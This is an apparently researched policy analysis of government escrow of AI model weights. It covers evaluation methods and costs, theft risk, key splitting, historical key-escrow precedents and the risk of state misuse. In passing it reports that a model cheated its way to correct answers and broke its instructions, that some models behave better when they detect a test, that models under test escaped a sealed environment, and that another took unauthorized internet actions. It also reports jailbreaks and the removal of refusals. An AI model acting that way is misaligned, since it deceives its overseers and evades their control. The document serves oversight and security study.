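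The institute also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations than short tasks.

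The joint test of Kimi K3 suggests what testers lose without the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on July 23, a week after Moonshot launched the model and a few days before it was due to publish the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than usual.

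Public weights also let many groups examine the same model, as happened with Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it could build complete attacks by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others also found the model unusually capable. CAISI rated it the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The research group Epoch AI placed it six to seven months behind closed models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A model deposited in secret would get this kind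 of checking only if the custodian gave several teams access.

But these published tests use only some of the methods that access to the weights allows. CAISI did not test a version of GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals removed, and its benchmarks need only prompts, tools and answers. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance. The evaluations are good evidence that independent testing is valuable, but they provide little evidence of how much more a regulator would find by retraining a model or studying its activations.

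### Why scores depend on the setup

A model's score depends partly on the prompt, the tools and the number of tokens it may use. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI also tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on one programming benchmark, which it thinks is likely due to differences in prompts, software and token limits. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent in CAISI's own report and 24 percent in the joint report published a week later.

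These differences are small, but an attacker may have a much better setup than the testers. Software that lets the model run programs, keep notes and recover from mistakes can turn a failed attack into a successful one without changing the weights. A regulator would have to keep improving its own tools, and a model that scored low in March might score high by September with better ones.

It can also be hard to tell why a model failed. When GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the simulated network, UK AISI couldn't tell from its progress alone whether the model lacked the necessary hacking skill or had lost track of a long plan. A better program for managing its notes might have fixed a planning problem, but a lack of skill might have required more training.

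High scores can also mislead. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model broke its instructions and reached some right answers by cheating, as Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. Testers therefore have to review what a model did as well as check its answer.

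Some models can also tell a test from real use and behave better during the test. Holding the weights does not by itself prevent this.

### Looking inside the model

Examining the activations might help with some of these problems. If a model responds "I don't know" when asked how to make a poison, but its activations resemble those it produces on questions it can answer, testers have a reason to look further. Testers who have the weights can record every activation and change some to see whether the answer changes.

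Researchers can now translate some of a model's internal activity into ordinary language, and Anthropic has trained Claude to do this with its own activations. A regulator could use such a translation as a lead, but testers would need to confirm it by other means because a fluent translation can still be wrong. They would also need to adapt the method to each deposited model, unless the developer had deposited its own tools.

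Researchers cannot yet fully explain how a large model works. On December 3, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, now puts more effort into safety work likely to produce benefits within about 18 months. The team uses some of its new methods to monitor models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and others on Google DeepMind's team explained that they had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. Both teams have full access to their own companies' weights, so a regulator with one copy should not expect to do better soon.

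### Hardware, staff and time

The tests are cheap to run. UK AISI's 70 short tasks, with five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, use at most 875 million tokens. Ten attempts at the simulated network use up to another billion. In its network tests, UK AISI estimated that 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At those rates, the whole set would cost less than $900 for GLM-5.2 and about $1,600 for either Opus model.

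But a custodian with its own copy has to pay for a whole cluster. Moonshot puts its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in the "3T" class, meaning about three trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up three terabytes. They would fill the memory of two servers with eight Nvidia B200 chips each, so the custodian would need a third server to leave room for handling requests. If each of the 24 chips rents for $5 an hour, the cluster costs $86,400 for 30 days.

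Further training can need far more memory. Common methods that update every weight use about 16 bytes per parameter, or 48 terabytes for this model, which requires at least 256 of the same chips. Testers could avoid most of that memory use by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged, though this might draw out less of the model's ability.

Staff would probably cost more than chips. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI, which took six people four months, is a rough guide to the labor needed. Nevada charges slot machine makers $200 an hour for its reviewers. At that rate, and with 160 hours of work per person each month, the budget for one serious evaluation would look like this.

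| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | 24 chips for 120 days | $345,600 |
| Further training | 256 chips for one week | $215,040 |
| Staff | Six people for four months | $768,000 |
| Total | | About $1.3 million |

This estimate leaves out secure premises and specialists in subjects such as biology. Still, a government could easily afford such testing for a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build. If the regulator examined 20 models a year this thoroughly, it would need 40 full-time testers and about $27 million. The British centre that inspected Huawei's code was about the same size, with 38 staff. Hiring 40 people who can retrain a frontier model may be harder than finding the money, because AI companies want the same people.

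Time is the tightest constraint. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, published the GLM-5.2 results on July 17, 31 days after the model's release. CAISI already had the benchmarks and staff, and its report describes no retraining. The joint report on Kimi K3 took a week, but the institutes called it preliminary. A standard set of tests would therefore just about fit into the 30 days that the June executive order allows. If a regulator took four months to test a frontier model, open-weight models might almost match that model's cyber skills by the time the results came out.

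### What the results can prove

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They did not claim more, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

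Failing to find a dangerous ability is much harder to interpret than finding one. If a model succeeds in 10 percent of attempts, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. A test of ten attempts could therefore easily miss the ability, while an attacker who kept trying would soon succeed.

More tests narrow the range without closing it. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program in any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. If those tasks are a fair sample of similar flaws, the model's true success rate p is probably below the value at which 41 failures in a row would have only a 5 percent chance:

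(1 − p)⁴¹ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.07.

The result is consistent with a success rate of up to 7 percent. The calculation assumes the same prompts, tools and token limits, and does not cover what the model could do after further training.

A regulator can make a negative result more convincing by putting more effort and resources into the test than a likely attacker would. Suppose the regulator removes the model's refusals, trains it on expert examples, and gives it good tools and ten times the attacker's budget. If the model still fails the easiest tasks, the regulator has good reason to think it wouldn't currently help much with that kind of attack. If the model fails only the hardest tasks, the conclusion is much weaker, because slightly better tools might let it succeed.

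No set of tests can show that a model is safe in general. The testers may overlook a danger, and any harm also depends on who uses the model, what it is connected to and how well people protect the systems it might attack. A regulator would also need evidence about the live service and the developer's procedures before approving a particular use.

Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. A useful report on a deposited model would state which version the regulator tested, whether the regulator removed the model's refusals or trained it further, and how many attempts and tokens the regulator allowed. The regulator could publish all of this while keeping the dangerous details secret.

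## The risk that deposited weights are stolen

Every deposit creates another copy of the weights that thieves can steal. If someone steals a custodian's copy, nobody can undo the theft, because the thief can duplicate the file within hours and send it anywhere. Those duplicates will still work even if the police catch the thief.

### What a thief could do with the weights

In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors at outside data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key and were using its models for work outside their job, including Claude Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The access had lasted several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their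 access by cancelling a key.

A thief who has a model's weights needs little else to use it. The American research institute RAND (2024) named only two other requirements in *Securing AI Model Weights*: hardware to run the model, and its architecture, which the thief might work out from the structure of the weights. The hardware is affordable, at about $86,400 a month for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A deposit complete enough for a regulator to test also contains the architecture, tokenizer and inference code, which would save the thief some work.

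Someone who stole the weights could remove the model's refusals, train it further and run as many copies as their hardware allowed. The developer would have no account to suspend and no logs to read. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could also redistribute the model without its refusals at scale. The thief could also use the weights to calculate prompts that get past the model's defenses, then try them on the developer's own service. Stolen weights would also be useful to rival developers because they can reveal some of the techniques used to produce them, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out.

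Rivals can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies said that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Keeping weights out of a government vault would not prevent this, but stealing the weights would give a rival the model itself rather than an imitation.

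Stolen weights would probably do most of their harm while the model is still new. Britain's AI Security Institute found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so a year after a closed model's release, a stolen copy might give a hacker little beyond what free models already offer. The advantage may last longer in other dangerous fields. For example, a closed model trained on unusual biological data could stay ahead of open models in biology for much longer.

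### Known leaks and breaches

As of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). RAND nevertheless counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked. In 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week someone posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown notices, but copies kept circulating. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral said that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models.

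In both leaks, the weights came from someone the developer had trusted with a copy, and nobody had to break into the developer's servers. A custodian would also be trusted with a copy. But the developers had shared these models fairly freely, so the leaks are a poor guide to how often a guarded deposit would leak.

The lack of confirmed thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. A hacker got into an internal OpenAI discussion forum in 2023, and the company told its staff and board but not the public, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach*. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

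In 2026, the threat came to include AI models themselves. According to the German broadcaster DW, OpenAI said that its models, including an unreleased one, were behind a July intrusion at Hugging Face, which stores many developers' model files. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure that models under test had used an unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access.

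A custodian that tests deposited models has to guard against the models as well as outsiders. Testers may remove a model's refusals and ask it to find security holes while it runs close to the other deposits. The test machines should have no internet connection and no route to the stored copies.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's scale matches defenses to attackers. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

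| Level | Attackers the defenses should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and multifactor login |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, with monitoring of every copy |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Strict control of access, through software that makes copying harder |
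| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, and eight independent layers of security |

RAND based the scale on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed about the lower levels but disagreed much more about the top two. Some thought the measures at level 3 would protect against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5.

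On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, told the newspaper that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (quoted in Mehta, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*.

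But Faisal also cites Anthropic's own risk report from August, which reaches much the same conclusion. The company wrote that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or state hackers using previously unknown flaws, and that no frontier developer's security was good enough against them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic security standard that covered criminal groups and employees, but covered state programs only if they used broad, untargeted techniques.

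Anthropic has been trying to improve its security. From April 2026, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. A deposit would work against this effort, because it would give a new group of people access to a new copy of the weights.

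The reported ratings cover only companies, so the best evidence about government custodians is their record with other secrets, which is mixed at best. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a three-year operation against government, defense and infrastructure networks. Sources said it had also affected facilities of the Energy Department, which could demand weights under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. However, a breach at some of the department's facilities doesn't show that hackers could reach its most secret networks.

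The closest precedent is probably the National Security Agency's loss of hacking tools, which a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published in 2016 and 2017. North Korean hackers then built one of the tools into WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded payment. It infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. Microsoft had already issued a fix for the flaw the tool exploited, so users who had updated their computers were safe. Thieves could keep using a stolen model to look for new flaws, and no single update would protect against that.

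### The cost of one more custodian

The following percentages are purely illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of losing a model's weights to a thief, and a custodian with its own usable copy has a 3 percent chance. If the two risks are independent, the weights stay safe only if both copies do, so the chance of a theft is

1 − 0.98 × 0.97 ≈ 0.049.

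The deposit raises the yearly risk of theft from 2 percent to about 4.9 percent, and the five-year risk from about 10 percent to 22 percent. The risk would be higher if many governments wanted copies. With ten custodians at 3 percent each, the chance of a theft in a single year would be about 28 percent.

RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its 38 ways to steal weights. Strong defenses at the developer don't protect the custodian's copy, and a thief will go for whichever copy is easier to steal. The risk also grows with the number of people who have access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a developer must limit access to the weights to the low tens of staff, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical. A testing team of 40 could reach that limit by itself.

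The sum also treats all thefts as equally bad. A thief who breaks into one developer gets that company's models, but an archive holding deposits from five developers could lose all of them in a single breach. Such an archive might attract a top-priority state operation, which individual companies rarely face.

### Splitting the key

Encryption can remove most of the added risk while the deposit is in storage. The developer encrypts the weights, gives the custodian the encrypted file, and splits the key among three separate holders so that any two of them can decrypt the file together. A thief who gets the file and one holder's share still can't read the weights.

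The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 20. The developer picks a slope at random, say 6, and draws the line y = 20 + 6x. The three holders each get the line's height at one point, which is 26 at x = 1, 32 at x = 2 and 38 at x = 3. If the holders of 26 and 38 meet, they can see that the line rises 12 in two steps, or 6 per step, so they subtract 6 from 26 to get 20. Someone with only the 26 doesn't know the slope, so the key could be anything. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like a clock, so that one share reveals nothing about the key.

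If each holder has an independent 3 percent risk of losing its share in a year, the chance that a thief gets at least two shares is

3 × 0.03² × 0.97 + 0.03³ ≈ 0.0026,

or about 0.26 percent. The first part covers the three ways to lose exactly two shares, and the second covers losing all three. Together with the developer's 2 percent, the yearly risk is now about 2.3 percent instead of 4.9, even if the thief already has the encrypted file.

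Using three holders also protects against accidents. If one holder's office burns down, the other two can still open the deposit. Requiring all three shares would make theft harder, but losing any one of them would make the deposit impossible to open.

A patient thief can weaken this protection by stealing one share now and another three years later. Over five years, each holder's chance of losing its share is about 14 percent, and the chance that at least two shares are lost is about 5.4 percent. The holders can prevent this by replacing their shares every year. They take new shares from a different line that passes through the same key, then destroy the old ones. An old share can't be combined with a new one to recover the key, so the five-year risk falls to about 1.3 percent.

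### When the holders share a weakness

The 0.26 percent depends on the three holders failing independently. In practice, they might all store their shares in the same brand of secure device, rent servers from the same cloud company or hire the same contractor to set up the system. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone finds a flaw that exposes all three. The total risk is then

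0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0026 ≈ 0.0126,

almost five times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared flaw. Adding a fourth or fifth holder with the same device would barely help.

The three holders should therefore differ in as many ways as possible, including their equipment, suppliers, staff and location. Three offices of one government department would not be very independent, because one corrupt administrator or one attack on the department's network might compromise all three.

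The encryption could be another shared weakness. On December 2, 2026, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, as Faisal reports, and said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. Eight technology companies urged organizations to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which mainly replaces the public-key methods that let strangers exchange secrets over the internet. A deposit could avoid those methods if the developer delivered the shares by hand. But the custodian should still protect the encrypted file from theft, because thieves may later be able to decrypt it.

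### When testers open the deposit

Splitting the decryption key among holders protects deposited weights while they stay encrypted. But to run the model, two holders have to combine their shares of the key, and the chips then work with decrypted weights. At that point, a thief can try to steal the weights without the key by targeting the machine or the people operating it.

If a full evaluation takes 120 days, the deposit would be open for about a third of the year. At the custodian's original risk of 3 percent a year, that would add about 1 percent, roughly four times the risk from the split key over the whole year. A regulator that tested the model continuously would lose almost all the benefit of splitting the key.

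Secure hardware can keep the weights encrypted in a chip's memory, but researchers with physical access to such hardware have extracted keys from it. In 2024, RAND recommended developing a device that would hold the weights and limit how users could interact with them. In July 2026, *AI Security Priorities* still presented hardware modules for weights as a research goal.

Limiting how fast data can leave the building is more practical, and a custodian can do it better than a developer. A commercial service that writes a trillion tokens a day sends out roughly four terabytes of text, so a two-terabyte model could in principle be smuggled out in half a day's traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes checking a developer's responses for hidden data, to slow such theft from minutes or hours to days or years. A testing team that sends out only scores and reports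 might need 100 megabytes a day, and at that rate the same model would take almost 55 years to smuggle out. The limit would not stop someone from walking out with a drive, so the custodian would still need guards and searches.

Even the best version of this design conflicts with level 5, RAND's highest security level. Level 5 bars any system for recovering keys or getting access by another route, which includes two holders who can combine their shares. The deposit could not meet level 5 unless RAND relaxed the rule, although the developer's own storage still could.

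### The Clipper chip and telephone interception

Governments have tried before to keep secret keys safe in escrow. In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The government would split each chip's unique key into two parts, one held by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other by the Treasury Department. Officials with legal authorization could obtain both parts and decrypt the calls.

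For this to work, each call had to carry a block of data that identified the chip. In 1994, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the chip checked this block with a code only 16 bits long. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took less than an hour on average, and then make encrypted calls that officials couldn't unlock. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government had given up on the chip by 1996. The project failed because users could evade it and didn't want it, and there is no public evidence that anyone stole the keys. A developer could similarly evade weight escrow by depositing a different model from the one it uses.

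In 2015, fifteen computer scientists and security experts published "Keys Under Doormats", a response to renewed calls for government access to encrypted data. They argued that stored keys would become a concentrated target for thieves, and that the added systems for access would create new security flaws. Modern messaging systems often discard each key after use, so a thief who breaks in can't read old messages. A system that kept keys for the police would lose this protection. The experts also asked how a company could grant access to one government and refuse another.

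A breach of American phone networks later gave these warnings some support. Since 1994, American law has required phone companies to build in the ability to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had reached systems used for these wiretaps. The following month, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied some information covered by court-ordered surveillance requests.

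The hackers did not necessarily get in through the interception systems. Salt Typhoon compromised hundreds of companies and also sought phone records and intelligence on senior officials, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Gallagher (2026) reports in *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* that the government had been warned about "perilous" weaknesses in the networks. The law had put a valuable target inside already insecure networks. An earlier case in Greece shows more directly how such a system can be misused. In 2004 and 2005, intruders secretly switched on the interception functions in Vodafone's equipment and tapped more than 100 phones, including the prime minister's.

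The comparison holds for weights in that a deposit would also concentrate something valuable in one place and create a procedure for accessing it. An attacker could steal the weights or impersonate someone authorized to use the procedure. The question about other governments also applies, because a developer that hands its weights to the US government will find it harder to refuse the EU or India.

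Weight escrow differs from phone interception and key escrow in some important ways. A custodian can leave a deposit on an unplugged drive, while phone companies have to keep interception equipment connected to a live network. A national key system would have had to cover millions of phones and answer routine police requests. A custodian might have a few dozen models and open each one a few times a year, so it could have several people present every time. Clipper would also have weakened the privacy of everyone who used it, whereas a deposit doesn't change how a chatbot's users encrypt their messages.

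Theft of weights is worse than a breach of a phone network in one respect, because expelling the intruders after they have copied the weights does not undo the theft. A phone company that expels intruders can still protect future calls. T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues did this in 2024 by cutting the cable to a compromised system, according to SC Media.

### Safer ways to make a deposit

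A regulator can reduce the risk of theft by holding less material, storing it elsewhere or keeping it for less time, but each option gives up some oversight.

| Design | What a thief could take from the regulator | What the regulator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hash only | Nothing that can run | Any test without the developer's help, and any way to recover a deleted model |
| Sealed copy at the developer's site | Nothing, since the copy is elsewhere | Secret or unannounced testing, and access if the developer locks the door |
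| Encrypted copy with a split key | An unreadable file, unless two holders also fail | Speed, since two holders must agree before testing starts |
| Copy deleted after a fixed period | Only recent models | Investigations that begin after the deadline |
| Copy handed over some months after release | Only older models | Independent tests when the model is newest |

The hash is the safest of these, but it is useful only as long as the developer keeps the matching file.

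The sealed copy has a precedent in nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency leaves a country's uranium in the operator's plant and uses seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it. A regulator could do the same with a locked room at the developer's data center that contains one copy of the weights and enough chips to run it. The room would still hold an extra copy, but the developer's existing defenses would protect it, and it would not have to leave the site.

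The weakness of this design became clear in December 2002, when North Korea removed the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. The removal of the seals alerted everyone at once, but the agency no longer had access to the material. An AI developer in a dispute with its regulator could shut inspectors out in much the same way. Its staff could also see whenever inspectors came to run a test.

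Deleting deposits on schedule limits how much a thief can find. If the yearly risk of theft is 3 percent, keeping a model for three months instead of a year cuts that risk to about 0.8 percent. But with a six-month limit, investigators couldn't examine the model if they learned of an incident after the custodian had deleted it. The rules could suspend deletion whenever someone reports an incident, though this wouldn't help with incidents that nobody has noticed.

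It is hard to prove that a custodian has deleted every copy of a file. Encrypting the deposit and splitting the key reduces this problem, because if two of the three key holders destroy their shares, the third can't decrypt any remaining copy. The regulator then has to trust two holders to destroy a short number, rather than a large organization to find and erase every backup.

Delaying the deposit would reduce the harm from theft because models lose value over time. The developer could file a hash at release and hand over the weights nine months later, when open-weight models may have caught up with much of what the model can do. This would preserve the model for later investigations if the developer failed. It would not help decide whether a new model is safe to release, which would require testing at the developer's site.

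### Could a government protect weights better than a company?

Supporters of deposits can reply that a government vault might be the safest place for the weights. Governments have spies who track foreign hackers, legal powers to vet staff, and long experience guarding nuclear secrets. A developer also has to keep its newest model running on thousands of connected chips to serve customers, while a custodian has no customers and could lock its copy in a room with no network, accepting that testing would be slow.

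RAND's work supports part of this argument. RAND says that reaching level 5 will probably require help from the national security community, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think the higher levels for protecting research secrets may require it too. Rosen wants AI companies to have access to classified threat assessments and government expertise.

However, a secure vault does not protect the developer's own copy. In the illustrative example, even a perfect custodian would leave the yearly risk at 2 percent. If the custodian's risk were 0.5 percent, the total would be about 2.5 percent, well below 4.9 percent but still above the 2 percent risk with no deposit.

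The total risk could fall if the government also helped the developer. Suppose officials share intelligence and vet the company's staff, and this halves the developer's risk to 1 percent. With a 0.5 percent risk at the vault, the total would be about 1.5 percent, down from 2 percent before the deposit. But the improvement comes entirely from the help, which the government could give without taking a copy. A deposit would improve security only if officials refused to help without one, or if they learned something useful to developers from running their own vault.

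A government would also have to build a vault as secure as the case for escrow assumes. If it rented space in a commercial data center, it would inherit that building's weaknesses. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report arguing that all the new American AI data centers were exposed to Chinese spying. Even a vault that kept foreign spies out would not stop the government from misusing the models.

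The reply is most convincing for models that a developer has retired. If the developer moved the weights to the vault and erased its own copies, the custodian's risk would replace the developer's instead of adding to it, and the total yearly risk of theft would fall from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. Investigators could still examine the model years later. But stealing a retired model would usually do the least harm, and the developer would have to give up using the model again.

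## Whether a deposit serves safety oversight or state control

Supporters of deposits think the law can restrict the officials in charge to safety testing. Critics expect those officials to use the models, and their power over releases, for other purposes.

### The argument for oversight

The case for a deposit has three premises:

1. Developers know much more about their models than the public does.
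2. An authority with independent access can find dangers that developers miss or hide.
3. The law can confine that authority to looking for them.

The public still learns mostly what developers allow, although critics can fairly say that the gap in knowledge has narrowed. California requires reports on new frontier models, and outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but the companies write the reports themselves and can end the evaluators' access.

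Independent testers can correct developers' claims, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But CAISI could have run that evaluation through an API, so the case supports independent testing more than it supports holding a copy of the weights. Supporters of deposits can reply that API access lasts only as long as the developer allows it.

A legal limit on the use of deposited models could last for decades and still fail in an emergency, when officials would most want to use them. The US census offers a precedent. The law barred the Census Bureau from passing people's answers to other agencies, but Congress suspended that protection in 1942. The next year the Bureau gave the Treasury the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Congress restored the protection after the war, and it has largely held since.

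### The argument for control

The case against a deposit also has three premises:

1. Whoever can delay a model's release, or run a copy of it, gains leverage over its developer and customers.
2. Officials will use that leverage for purposes other than safety.
3. Secrecy prevents anyone else from noticing and correcting the misuse.

A deposited copy of a model could add to the considerable leverage that governments already have over developers through contracts and export controls. A government that depends on a developer's servers has a reason to keep the developer in business and stay on good terms with it. With its own working copy, the government could cut the developer off and keep using the model.

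Nevada is a partial counterexample to the prediction that officials will misuse their leverage. The state has examined slot machine code for decades, and one corrupt employee committed the best-known abuse. Critics can reply that Nevada's government has no use for slot machine software, whereas any spy agency could use a model that finds security flaws. The temptation to misuse a model grows with its abilities, so it is greatest for the models that most need testing.

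Courts and reporters sometimes expose what officials have done in the name of national security, but they usually need someone who knows of the harm. A developer knows when officials have blocked a model's release and can sue, but it might never find out that they had used its deposited model for spying.

### The order that took two models offline

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 for general use three days earlier. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, quotes the letter and explains that Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid the difficulties of complying.

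The government gave a security reason. It considered the models among the "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The concern was reasonable for models this good at finding software flaws.

The process is harder to defend. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) says the order did not follow a systematic evaluation. Another company had found the jailbreak and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities, according to Sexton, but the government treated it very differently. The administration eventually lifted the restrictions without explaining why or what had made the model safe.

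The order and the shutdown are well documented, but the motive is not. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials were not seriously worried about the model and notes that they had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year. This suggestion is a guess that a written explanation from the government could have confirmed or refuted. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, so the two sides disagree mainly about how it should do so.

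The dispute also interrupted the government's own work. Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA) temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. If the agency had held a working copy, it could have kept using the model while everyone else had no access, and officials would have had one fewer reason to lift the order. But a custodian with a copy and a standard procedure could have tested the jailbreak before anyone ordered a shutdown.

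### Who gets a new model first

The evidence that the White House chooses who may use new models is weaker. Constantin cites a CNBC report based on two unnamed sources. Anthropic and OpenAI used to choose the early users of their cybersecurity models, through programs called Project Glasswing and Daybreak, but the sources said the government now had to approve the partner lists. The White House says participation is voluntary.

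Both accounts could be accurate. After seeing Anthropic switch off two models in June, a company could cooperate in July without being explicitly threatened. MacCarthy calls the American framework "voluntary in name only" because the government could respond to a refusal with export controls. Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication, reported that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Anthropic and OpenAI both objected that the government's demands were excessive for the safety problems officials had identified.

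The government has a plausible safety reason for controlling early access to a model. If power companies and banks get the model before hackers do, they can use it to find and fix their own security weaknesses. Early access also has commercial value, because it gives a company a better tool than competitors without it have. Without published criteria, a company that officials leave out can't tell whether they doubted its security or disliked its politics.

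### The NSA as judge and user

The NSA's director decides which models the June executive order covers, and the agency also wants to use such models. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an industry event. A separate national security directive required defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their staff without delay.

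Defense One relays a New York Times report, based on current and former officials, that the NSA was trying out versions of Mythos. The agency was reportedly testing the defenses of American military networks and seeing how well the model found weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Kosiba did not say which companies had given the NSA access or whether any had provided an unreleased model.

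There is a sensible case for having the NSA do the judging. Few other agencies know as much about hacking, and some of the best test material is classified. Staff who use a model every day may also notice abilities that a formal test would miss.

But the agency's two roles give it conflicting interests. If it finds a model exceptionally good at hacking, a longer delay protects the public but also gives the NSA more time with a tool its rivals lack. The agency might also prefer not to disclose the flaws the model finds. It reportedly used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before telling Microsoft. There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed an AI model for its own benefit, but outsiders would struggle to detect such a delay because the threshold is classified.

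The government could reduce the conflict without losing the NSA's expertise. CAISI could run the tests and judge the results, while the NSA supplied classified questions. If the NSA wanted to use the model, it could buy access under a contract, as other agencies do.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

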